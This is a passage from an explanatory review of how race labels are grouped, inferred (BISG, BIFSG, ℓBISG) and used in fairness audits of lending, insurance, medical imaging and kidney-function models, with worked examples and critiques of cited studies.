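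Analysts still use broad categories even when they have more detailed data. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, published in 2026, also used MIMIC emergency visits. It reduced 33 race entries to five by taking the first word of each entry and putting the rarer ones in "Other". This rule puts patients recorded only as Portuguese in "Other", whereas Movva and colleagues counted them as White.

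A disparity measured for a leftover category such as "Other" is especially hard to interpret, because developers can't tell which patients to study or what to fix. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study of 112,077 cancer patients in which models that predicted return to hospital passed a common fairness test for Black patients compared with White patients. The models failed it only for patients recorded as "Other", who made up less than 6% of the total and may have included mislabeled people.

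Some researchers look for poorly served groups without using race. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) grouped chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions by features a model had learned, and found that performance differed more between these groups than between groups based on recorded information such as sex. This method is good for finding images on which a model fails, but it can't replace a comparison by race because its groups need not match any racial group.

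### People who give more than one race

An analyst must also decide where to count people who tick more than one race. Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients who have a disease and have all labelled their race correctly. It misses the disease in 10% of the 9,000 who ticked only White, 24% of the 400 who ticked only American Indian, and 12% of the 600 who ticked both. The numbers are invented, but it is realistic for the mixed group to be larger than the group who ticked only American Indian.

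| Rule for people who ticked both | American Indian patients | American Indian rate | White rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put them in a separate multiracial group | 400 | 24.0% | 10.0% | 14.0 points |
| Count them only as American Indian | 1,000 | 16.8% | 10.0% | 6.8 points |
| Count them only as White | 400 | 24.0% | 10.1% | 13.9 points |
| Count them in both groups | 1,000 | 16.8% | 10.1% | 6.7 points |

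The largest measured gap is more than twice the smallest, although every row uses the same patients, answers and model predictions. All the figures are correct. The 14-point gap comes from comparing people who ticked only one box, and the 6.7-point gap from comparing everyone who ticked American Indian with everyone who ticked White. If an auditor reports either number without the rule for grouping people, readers cannot tell which comparison it describes.

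A single multiracial group keeps the other groups separate, but like any broad category, it can hide differences among the people in it. *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records* (Krobath, 2025) pooled eight studies of children's health and found 22 racial and ethnic combinations among 732 multiracial children. The most common were White and Hispanic (37%) and White and Black (23%). A model could work well for one of these groups and badly for the other, and the multiracial average wouldn't show it. Yan and colleagues put multiracial patients in one group with American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people who had chosen "other".

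Ranking the categories in a priority order places each person in one group, so the groups add up to 100% and the analyst can use ordinary statistical methods. But the usual rule in US civil rights reports puts Hispanic ahead of every race, so a Black Hispanic patient is counted only as Hispanic, and the model's errors on such patients count only towards the Hispanic error rate.

Counting people in every group they chose suits most audits, which test whether a model works for people who identify with a group. It also keeps small groups as large as possible. Gosciak and colleagues counted Hispanic patients both as Hispanic and under their race, so their group shares add up to about 109%. Ouyang and colleagues counted the Hispanic patients in the same registry only as Hispanic. The two studies' figures for White patients aren't directly comparable, because only those from Gosciak and colleagues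 include White Hispanic patients.

If an analyst has the original answers, the safest choice is to count each person in every group they ticked, and to report the largest combinations separately where there are enough people. The groups then overlap, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two separate groups no longer applies. The analyst can instead repeatedly resample patients with replacement, keeping each patient's answers together, and recalculate the gap each time.

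## Race inferred from names and addresses

Auditors who have no race labels, such as those checking a US credit card company's model, usually infer race from the surnames and addresses the company already has. They depend on self-reported race both to make the inference and to check it. Census tables show how people with a given surname, or in a given neighbourhood, described their race. Researchers can then compare the inferred labels with people's own answers in voter files and mortgage applications.

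### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. For someone with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who chose r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in the area. The sum covers every category, so the probabilities add up to one.

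The example here is a person called Lee who lives in a mostly White part of Autauga County, Alabama. The surname and national figures below come from *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022), and the local figures come from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019). Dividing a group's share of the local population by its share of the national population gives a number proportional to P(g | r), the probability that a member of group r lives in area g.

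| Category | People named Lee | Local share | National share | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.8% | 1% | 5.0% | 12% |
| Black | 16.9% | 10% | 12.4% | 19% |
| Hispanic | 2.0% | 2% | 16.5% | 0.3% |
| White | 37.3% | 86% | 66.1% | 68% |

Someone called Lee is most likely to be Asian based on the surname alone, but adding the address makes White the most likely category. The local shares are rounded, and small differences in them affect this estimate. If the true Asian share were 1.5% instead of 1%, Lee's probability of being Asian would be 17%. The same address barely changes the estimate for someone called Washington, whose probability of being Black is 91% to 92% with or without it.

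BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is often false, because relatives share surnames and live near one another. A Korean neighbourhood will also have more Lees than a Filipino one, though the census tables count both groups as Asian. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, used voter files to adjust the probabilities and found that standard BISG is consistently less accurate for small groups. A common variant, BIFSG, adds first names by multiplying each term by P(f | r), the share of people of race r who have first name f.

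*STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative method, reports that BISG mislabels 15.1% of Florida voters. BISG often labels members of racial minorities as White if they live in affluent neighbourhoods, so its errors are correlated with income, and therefore with many of the outcomes that auditors study.

### Likeliest category or weighted average

An auditor can label Lee White, or count Lee as 68% of a White applicant, 19% of a Black applicant and 12% of an Asian one. With weighting, the estimated approval rate for group r is

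Σ pᵢᵣ yᵢ / Σ pᵢᵣ

where pᵢᵣ is the probability that person i belongs to group r, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved that person and 0 otherwise.

Auditors who assign categories often drop anyone whose highest probability is below a threshold. With surnames alone, a 90% threshold would keep everyone named Washington or Rodriguez and drop everyone named Lee. Kozlowski and colleagues tested such rules on 1.6 million US authors of scientific articles and found they undercount Black authors and overcount White ones, because surnames predict race better for some groups than for others.

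Chen and colleagues explain how each approach distorts the measured gap between groups. Suppose a richer and a poorer neighbourhood each have 100 loan applicants, all from group A or group B. Group A makes up 70% of applicants in the richer neighbourhood and 30% in the poorer one. An auditor who knows only the applicants' addresses and assigns each person to the most likely group will label everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B. The first two policies in this table come from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are added examples that use the same neighbourhoods.

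| Lender's approvals | True gap | Gap with likeliest category | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer area, nobody in the poorer | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poorer area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 points | 46 | 18 |
| Richer area: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poorer area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 points | 54 | 22 |
| 80% of A and 50% of B in both areas | 30 points | 12 | 5 |

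Assigning each person the most likely category turns a comparison of groups into a comparison of neighbourhoods. This tends to overstate a gap when people of any race do worse in areas where the disadvantaged group is concentrated. In the last row, neighbourhood does not affect anyone's chances, so the label errors are unrelated to the outcome within each group, and the measured gap shrinks by the amount given by the attenuation formula.

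Weighting estimates the approval gap between racial groups correctly when people with the same name and address have the same chance of approval regardless of race. It understates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than others with the same names and addresses, and overstates it if that group does better. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) points out that weighting is therefore biased whenever a lender treats otherwise similar people differently by race, which is what many audits are meant to detect.

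Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, comparing the results with applicants' reported race. The public data has no surnames, so they inferred race from location alone. Assigning categories overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. Those who still had labels came mainly from the most segregated areas.

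*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) offers a correction called BIRDiE. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are known. If approval rates differ by surname among people in the same place, BIRDiE attributes the difference to race. This assumption is often more plausible than the one behind weighting, but it fails if a lender reacts to the name itself, or if a racial category combines groups with different surnames and different incomes.

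### Bounds on the true gap

Auditors usually have one dataset with names, addresses and outcomes, and another, such as the census, with names, addresses and race. Neither contains both race and outcomes. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that such data are generally consistent with many racial gaps in outcomes, and shows how to calculate the smallest range that contains them all.

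The third policy in the table shows how wide the range can be. The auditor sees 77 approvals in the richer area and 23 in the poorer one, and knows how many members of each group live there. In the richer area, between 47 and 70 of the approvals must have gone to group A, because A has 70 members there and B has only 30. In the poorer area, A could have received anywhere from none to all 23 approvals. A's overall approval rate is therefore between 47% and 93%, and the gap is anywhere from 6 points in B's favour to 86 points in A's, compared with a true gap of 30 points.

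The same calculation gives exactly 40 points under the first policy, because everyone in each area received the same decision. Bounds are narrow when names and addresses predict either race or the outcome very well. Otherwise, an auditor needs an extra assumption, such as BIRDiE's, or self-reported race for some of the people.

### Car insurance premiums in North Carolina

Auditors often put inferred race into a regression to estimate the gap that remains after allowing for factors such as age. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when inferred race is the only predictor, each group's coefficient is a mixture of the true group effects, just as the error rate of a mislabelled group is a mixture of true rates. If most of the mislabelled people belong to a large majority group, the minority coefficients shift towards the majority's.

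Xin and colleagues tested this on 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then used BIFSG to infer each voter's most likely race. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than White voters. In the middle column, every voter is assigned the average premium for their self-reported group, which isolates the effect of mixing.

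| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

With inferred race, the gap in actual premiums between Black and White voters came out 29% too large, while the Asian and Hispanic gaps came out too small. Mixing the groups would by itself shrink every gap. Of the 379,681 people labelled Black, 22% had called themselves White, which lowers the average premium for that group. Another 140,072 Black voters were labelled White, which raises the White average.

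The gap for Black voters remained too large after Xin and colleagues adjusted for age and gender ($3.26 instead of $2.55), and after they also adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27 instead of $1.74). For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted gaps were within 6 cents of the correct ones. The evidence that inferred race distorts adjusted gaps therefore comes mainly from Black voters.

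The likely cause is that BIFSG's errors vary with a neighbourhood's racial makeup. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the statewide share, the method's net overcount of Black voters rose by about 22. (The paper defines the overcount with the subtraction reversed, but its averages match the voter counts only in this direction.) White people in heavily Black areas are more likely to be labelled Black, and if those areas have high premiums, the error widens the gap. Errors that local racial composition and income did not explain were also related to premiums.

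This test is an unusually difficult case for inferred race because the premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender. An insurer's real prices also depend on driving records and credit, so location would probably matter less. Xin and colleagues also used only the most likely racial category for each voter. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that weighting by the probability of each category would have been more accurate, because voters of different races in the same ZIP code faced nearly the same premiums.

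Some of the paper's descriptions of BIFSG's accuracy are too favourable. The 73.9% figure for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who had called themselves Black. BIFSG correctly labelled only 65% of all Black voters. Xin and colleagues also describe the errors between Black and White as fairly balanced, a condition for their proof that mislabelling always reduces the variation in predicted values. But BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black.

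### Companies with some self-reported labels

A company that persuades some users to report their race can compare inferred labels with their answers, and also has data on their outcomes. The US organisation Upturn ran such a test with data from the ride-hailing company Uber, whose users had agreed to share their self-reported demographics for research. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used the data to examine whether companies should infer race to look for discrimination, which some advocates support and others consider too inaccurate. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that the quality of BISG's inferences varies with age. People who agree to share their race may differ from other users, so their answers are an imperfect benchmark.

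LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company combines these self-reports with BISG probabilities to test its ranking models without storing an inferred race for anyone.

One team calculates race probabilities, and the product team holds the model's results. They match members through encrypted identifiers that neither team can trace back to a person. The product team encrypts its results so that the first team can multiply them by the race probabilities and add them up without reading them. The product team then decrypts only the group totals, and the system deletes the data on individuals. To protect members who reported their race, the system also replaces about 5% of their answers with a different category chosen at random before the calculation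 starts.

LinkedIn found no statistically significant racial differences in two systems. For the system that ranks members, it grouped Black, Hispanic and Native American members together and compared them with everyone else. For the other, which recommends items, it compared recommendation quality across six groups.

These results are only weak evidence that the systems treat people equally. Because the method uses weighting, it tends to understate a gap if members of one group do worse than members of other groups with similar names and addresses. The random replacements and a step that lowers very high probabilities make the groups even harder to tell apart. LinkedIn also checks whether confidence intervals overlap, but they can overlap even when the difference between groups is statistically significant. Encryption protects members' privacy but doesn't make the race probabilities more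 accurate.

### Name lists instead of surname tables

BISG needs a table of surnames by race, which most countries don't have. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with lists of names typical of each group, which a large language model can write. Software converts each name into numbers, so that similar names have similar numbers, and estimates how likely the name is to belong on each list. This step alone is unreliable. For example, the language model put Lee on its Asian list, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

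ℓBISG corrects for this by looking at where the names occur. Suppose names of a certain type belong to 42% of people in a town where 80% of residents are from group X, and to 18% of people in a town where 20% are. If x is the share of group X with such names and y is the share of everyone else, then

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.42

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.18

The solution is x = 0.5 and y = 0.1. The method can then use these shares in Bayes' rule, as BISG does, without a count of names by race.

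Chasalow and colleagues tested ℓBISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina, the 1900 US census, and a Lebanese voter file that records religious sect. ℓBISG was about as accurate as standard BISG where the two could be compared. In the Florida file, using standard BISG to assign each voter a single category overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points, while adding up the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

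An auditor could use ℓBISG to look for people from groups that US surname tables leave out, such as Iranians. But the auditor would still need either data on where Iranians live or name lists accurate enough to work without it, as well as self-reported ethnicity for some people to check the results.

### What inferred labels inherit from the form

The Census Bureau's surname tables sort people into six categories: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. These categories follow the 1997 federal standard, which has no Middle Eastern category, so BISG is likely to give Leila a high probability of being White even though she ticks Asian. A company that now asks its customers the combined question can't compare their answers directly with labels inferred from these tables.

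The tables can also be old. LinkedIn's system uses 2010 census data, and the CFPB's original version combined surnames from 2000 with neighbourhoods from 2010. The 2000 surname table leaves out names with fewer than 100 holders, which excludes about 10% of the population, including many people with uncommon minority surnames. For listed names, the Census Bureau hides very small counts to protect privacy. The CFPB divided the total of the hidden counts evenly among the affected categories, while Kozlowski and colleagues set those categories to zero.

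The method handles multiracial people poorly. A BISG estimate of 50% Black and 50% White means that the person is equally likely to have chosen either category, not that they chose both. The tables include a multiracial category, but few surnames predict it. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped the multiracial and American Indian categories because so few authors seemed to belong to either. Xin and colleagues put multiracial voters in "Other", and BIFSG correctly identified only 13% of the people in that group.

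BISG also depends on the next census asking about race. If the government removes the question in 2030, as it proposed in 2026, auditors would have to keep using older tables or turn to less reliable sample surveys. ℓBISG would not need new surname tables, but its standard form still requires counts of each group by area.

### Regulators' use of inferred race

The CFPB used BISG to look for discrimination in car loans. In 2013, Ally, a large car lender, agreed to pay $98 million to settle allegations by the CFPB and the Department of Justice that it had charged minority borrowers more. By 2016, similar cases had followed against Honda's finance company, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's finance company. Republican staff in the House of Representatives called the CFPB's approach "junk science".

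Much of the statistical criticism came from a 2014 study by Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane, prepared for a lenders' trade association. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) reports that they could not reproduce the CFPB's measure from its published code. The car dealers' association NADA, which also opposed the CFPB's approach, cites their finding that it overestimated the number of African Americans by 41%. The trade magazine *F&I and Showroom* reported that BISG inflated the difference in interest paid by African Americans by 87% in a test on mortgage data.

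The magazine also reported that with an 80% threshold, BISG correctly identified African Americans less than a quarter of the time. This probably means that fewer than a quarter of African Americans reached the threshold, not that most people above it belonged to another group. If so, the result is a good argument against using a high threshold, but not against using the probabilities as weights.

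The CFPB defended its use of BISG in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). Regulators need some substitute for the missing labels to enforce the law. BISG is more accurate than surname or address alone, and the agency said BISG was only one factor in its reviews. Zhang, an economist at another US bank regulator, likewise found in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (2018) that BISG predicted mortgage applicants' reported race better than the simpler methods. But Xin and colleagues cite Zhang's study as evidence that regressions using BISG labels overstate disparities. The agency's defence is convincing for using BISG to decide which lenders to investigate, but weaker for using it to calculate how much a lender should pay, because the estimated disparity can depend on how the agency uses the probabilities.

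Insurance regulators have since considered similar tests. In 2023, Colorado drafted a rule that would require life insurers to infer applicants' race with BIFSG every year and compare approvals and premiums, adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap above a set size would lead to further tests of the data behind the decisions. Xin and colleagues' results suggest that an insurer could pass because mislabelling shrank a real gap, or fail because the labelling errors correlated with high neighbourhood prices.

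A life insurers' trade association proposed a more flexible version in 2024 that would also control for the output of the insurer's own model. That change could matter more than the method used to infer race. If the model gives Black applicants worse scores, comparing only people with similar scores would hide most of the resulting gap, even if every race label were correct.

New York gives insurers more choice. In a 2024 letter, its financial regulator encourages them to measure differences between groups. It doesn't expect them to collect data on race, but lets them infer it using accepted statistical methods.

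## Models trained on race labels

BISG predicts race from names and addresses. Other models predict it from medical images, though radiologists generally can't see race in them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained such models on chest X-rays from MIMIC, CheXpert and Emory University in Atlanta, and on chest scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck and hand.

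### Predicting race from X-rays and scans

The chest X-ray models classified patients as Asian, Black or White, and the other models classified them only as Black or White. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them in different ways. They also left out groups such as Native Americans because there were too few patients. The labels for MIMIC and CheXpert came from hospital records.

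The performance measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the probability that the model gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient from another group. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The lower rows of this table show how well race can be predicted without the image, from characteristics that might have explained the model's performance.

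| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same dataset as in training | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, different dataset | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest scan, different dataset | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses alone | Up to 0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | Up to 0.55 |

None of these characteristics comes close to explaining the result. The X-ray models also predicted race well without the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, and usually from only one ninth of it. Using X-rays from a single site or a single type of equipment made little difference. After one kind of filtering, the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that an image was an X-ray, but a model could still predict race from it.

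A model trained on patients with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75. Matching the groups may have meant discarding many images, which would itself reduce accuracy, but differences in disease could still explain more of the models' accuracy than the paper's summary suggests.

### What high accuracy shows about the label

A high AUC limits how many labels can be wrong. Suppose a model separates the true groups perfectly, and the label errors have nothing to do with the image. Let p be the share of patients recorded as Black who truly belong to that group, and q the share of the other patients who truly don't. The AUC measured against the recorded labels is then

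(p + q) / 2

A less accurate model would have a lower AUC. The AUC for Black patients in MIMIC was 0.98, so p + q must be at least 1.96. The attenuation factor p + q − 1 is then at least 0.96, so errors of this kind would shrink a measured gap between Black patients and other patients by at most 4%.

This is compatible with the poor agreement between hospital records and self-report for some groups, because the study covered only patients recorded as Asian, Black or White. About 15% of the patients in MIMIC and 28% of those in CheXpert had none of the three labels. The AUC also can't reveal labeling errors that a model can learn. If clerks recorded nearly all Iranian patients as White, a model could learn to do the same and still score well.

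A model can predict a social category from anything that differs between the groups on average, including how staff take the image, so a high AUC does not show that race is a biological property. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The researchers concluded that the models relied on other characteristics that tend to differ between racial groups.

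*RadDiff* (2026) presents software for describing how two sets of X-rays differ. It compares images that a classifier confidently labelled White or Asian, and concludes that race prediction comes largely from non-biological cues. This comparison is weak evidence about how the classifier works, because the two sets could differ in ways that the classifier never used. Practices at a single hospital also can't easily explain why Gichoya and colleagues' models worked at other hospitals, unless the hospitals share those practices.

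### From recognising race to unequal errors

A model that can predict race doesn't necessarily use race to make a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their study didn't test whether they do. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that one chest X-ray model encoded more information about race than radiologists could detect, and that it systematically missed disease in Black and female patients. The encoded information about race didn't necessarily cause the missed diagnoses.

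Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, show one way the first could lead to the second. They trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms after deliberately mislabelling some of the dense cases in one group. They grouped the mammograms by scanner manufacturer, which a model can identify perfectly.

When the mislabelled cases came from Fujifilm scanners, which supplied 2.7% of the images, the model's detection rate fell from 92% to 75% on those scanners and hardly changed on the others. When they came from a random third of the images, which a model can't distinguish from the rest, the detection rate stayed at about 91% for everyone. As with the Fujifilm scanners, if doctors often overlook a disease in Black patients, a model that can recognise race could learn to overlook it in Black patients alone.

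Another possible explanation is the way staff take X-rays. *RadDiff* summarises work by Lotter, who found that this can make patients of some races appear less abnormal, so a model misses more disease in them. One factor is the view, meaning whether the beam passes through the chest from the front or the back. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter reduced the racial gap in missed disease by using a separate decision threshold (the score above which a model calls an image positive) for each view.

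Lotfinia and colleagues examined whether racial gaps come from the threshold or from how well models rank images. A model can rank images equally well within every group even if one group's scores are all slightly higher. A shared threshold will then produce fewer missed cases in that group but a higher false-positive rate, which is the share of images without a finding that the model wrongly calls positive. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, covering 13 findings and nine publicly available encoders, which convert an image into a list of numbers.

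| Largest gap between racial groups | MIMIC | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Models with a statistically significant AUC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap in false-positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Models with a statistically significant false-positive gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |

A lower false-positive rate often came with more missed cases. Among MIMIC patients under 40, the median false-positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but the models detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in White patients.

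In the data pooled from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC, although none did within either hospital. All of the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC and most of the Asian ones from CheXpert, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races.

The paper's full title states that the differences "arise at the shared decision threshold", a stronger claim than its evidence supports. In MIMIC, an AUC gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 before the test could detect it. A model could therefore rank one group's images noticeably less accurately than another's without producing a significant result. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the groups' AUCs to be equal.

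Balancing the training images by race seems unlikely to close the false-positive gap. The median gap within hospitals was 9.2 points for the public encoders, 9.6 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and 9.3 for an untrained encoder with random weights.

Hospitals could narrow the gap by using a different threshold for each racial group. But they would then need a race label for every patient, and a patient with a wrong label would get another group's threshold. Lotter's method avoids this problem by setting a threshold for each X-ray view, so the hospital doesn't need to know the patient's race.

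### The race term in kidney function estimates

For about two decades, doctors used race as an input when estimating how well a patient's kidneys worked. The standard measure is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how researchers built an influential equation in 1999. They had direct measurements for 1,628 patients with kidney disease, and used 1,070 of them to choose from a list of possible predictors that included age, sex, weight and ethnicity. They tested the result on the other 558. A 2009 successor, as given in *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit*, had this form:

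GFR = 141 × min(C/k, 1)^a × max(C/k, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

C is creatinine, k is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and a is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The last term raised every Black patient's estimate by 15.9%, because researchers had found higher average creatinine levels in Black people.

The equation had no intermediate value for people with both Black and White ancestry. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5, one Black parent and one White parent, it gave 62 if his record listed him as Black and 54 if it didn't. Doctors treat a value below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so a clerk's choice of category could determine whether he received the diagnosis.

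Studies testing the equation also divided people into two groups. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation* used data from a large US study of kidney patients, who reported their own race, but sorted them into Black and non-Black to match the formula. A British study, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, left out people of mixed ethnicity, so it can't show which version of the equation suited them better.

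Researchers disagreed about whether the race term made estimates more accurate. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* studied Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. On average, the equation overestimated their GFR by 3.1 with the race term and underestimated it by 1.7 without it. But the *Analysis* paper points out that estimates tend to look too high among people selected for low measurements. Some of those measurements will be unusually low by chance, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the race term was wrong.

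*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that removing the race term would raise the share of Black adults classified as having the disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of about 981,000 people. Diagnosis could give some of them access to treatment sooner, while others might be diagnosed unnecessarily.

Researchers fitted a new equation without race instead of just deleting the race term from the old one. In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory adopt it immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The new equation gives the man in the example an estimate of 56, whatever his recorded race. This is lower than his old estimate as a Black patient and higher than his old estimate as a non-Black patient.

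In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) bases an objection on the same upward shift for non-Black patients. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis, and argues that the old equation had led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR.

The review *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies with different conclusions. One found that the equation without race placed patients in the right stage of disease about as often as before, with modest bias. The other found that leaving out race made the estimates more biased and less accurate. Both found cystatin C, another substance in the blood, promising because estimates based on it were about equally accurate without a race term. Measuring cystatin C seems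 the better solution because it reduces the need for a label that stands in for something else, as measuring skin tone does when testing an oximeter.

### Equalising error rates across mislabelled groups

Developers can also use race labels as a constraint, training a model to make as few errors as possible while requiring its error rates to be similar across racial groups. If some labels are wrong, the error rates can still differ between the true groups even when they are similar for the recorded ones.

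In the earlier attenuation example of 10,000 patients, the model misses 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The developer could lower the decision threshold for everyone recorded as B until the two recorded groups have the same miss rate.

| True group | Recorded group | Patients | Missed after the change | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 7,840 | 784 | 10.0% |
| B | A | 300 | 60 | 20.0% |
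| A | B | 160 | 8 | 5.0% |
| B | B | 1,700 | 185 | 10.9% |

The miss rate is now 10.4% in both recorded groups, but it is 9.9% for patients who truly belong to A and 12.3% for those who truly belong to B. The change did not help the B patients recorded as A, and the model still misses one in five of them.

If the label errors had remained unrelated to the model's errors within each true group, equal rates in the two recorded groups would have meant equal rates in the true groups, because mislabeling would have shrunk any gap without eliminating it. The developer's adjustment broke that condition by making the threshold depend on the recorded label. A model that receives the label as an input could learn a similar dependence during training.

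Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove a limit on how large the remaining unfairness can be. Suppose no recorded group's miss rate is higher than the overall rate. Then for each true group j,

miss rate for group j − overall miss rate ≤ TV(pⱼ, p̂ⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the distribution of characteristics among people who truly belong to group j, and p̂ⱼ is the distribution among people recorded in it. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two groups in how common any characteristic is. For example, if 30% of the true members and 20% of the recorded members are over 65, the distance is at least 0.1.

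An analyst usually can't calculate this distance directly. But if the recorded group is the same size as the true one, the distance can't exceed the share of true members whom the data place in another group. In the example, that share is 15% for group B, and the 15-point limit holds even though the recorded group is slightly smaller than the true one. The limit is very loose, since B's actual miss rate is 1.9 points above the overall rate.

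The limit is least useful for the groups with the least accurate labels. For Pacific Islanders in the linked health records, it could be more than 80 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues also propose two training methods that account for wrong labels. One considers every possible group within a chosen distance of the recorded group and requires the model to be fair even in the worst case. The other uses a misclassification matrix from a smaller dataset with both true and recorded labels, which rules out many of the worst cases and makes the method less conservative.

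The experiments used the Adult dataset, with White, Black and "other" as the true groups, and randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the race labels. Each model had to identify high earners in every group at least about as often as it did overall. Models trained the ordinary way on the altered labels violated this requirement more as the label error rate increased. Models trained with the two new methods met it on average at every error rate, but they predicted income less accurately, and the more cautious method was the least accurate.

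A model that predicts a low income for everyone would also pass, because it would identify no high earners in any group. A cautious method can therefore achieve equality by making the model less useful. The random errors in the test were equally common in every group, unlike those in hospital or court records.

### Using an image model to estimate label errors

These methods need an estimate of how many labels are wrong. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. For a face labelled Black, they would compare captions along the lines of "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo without a Black person". If the second matches better, they count the label as wrong. They estimate that 2% of the labels in their main set of face images are wrong.

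They then trained models to keep the AUC similar within and between groups, while allowing for that share of errors. Most of their tests used gender or age instead of race. The table shows the largest difference between any group's AUC and the overall AUC in the Adult dataset, after they randomly changed some of the gender labels.

| Training method | 10% of labels changed | 50% of labels changed |
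|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| InterFairAUC, an earlier method | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| MinimaxFairAUC, an earlier method | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.033 | 0.032 |

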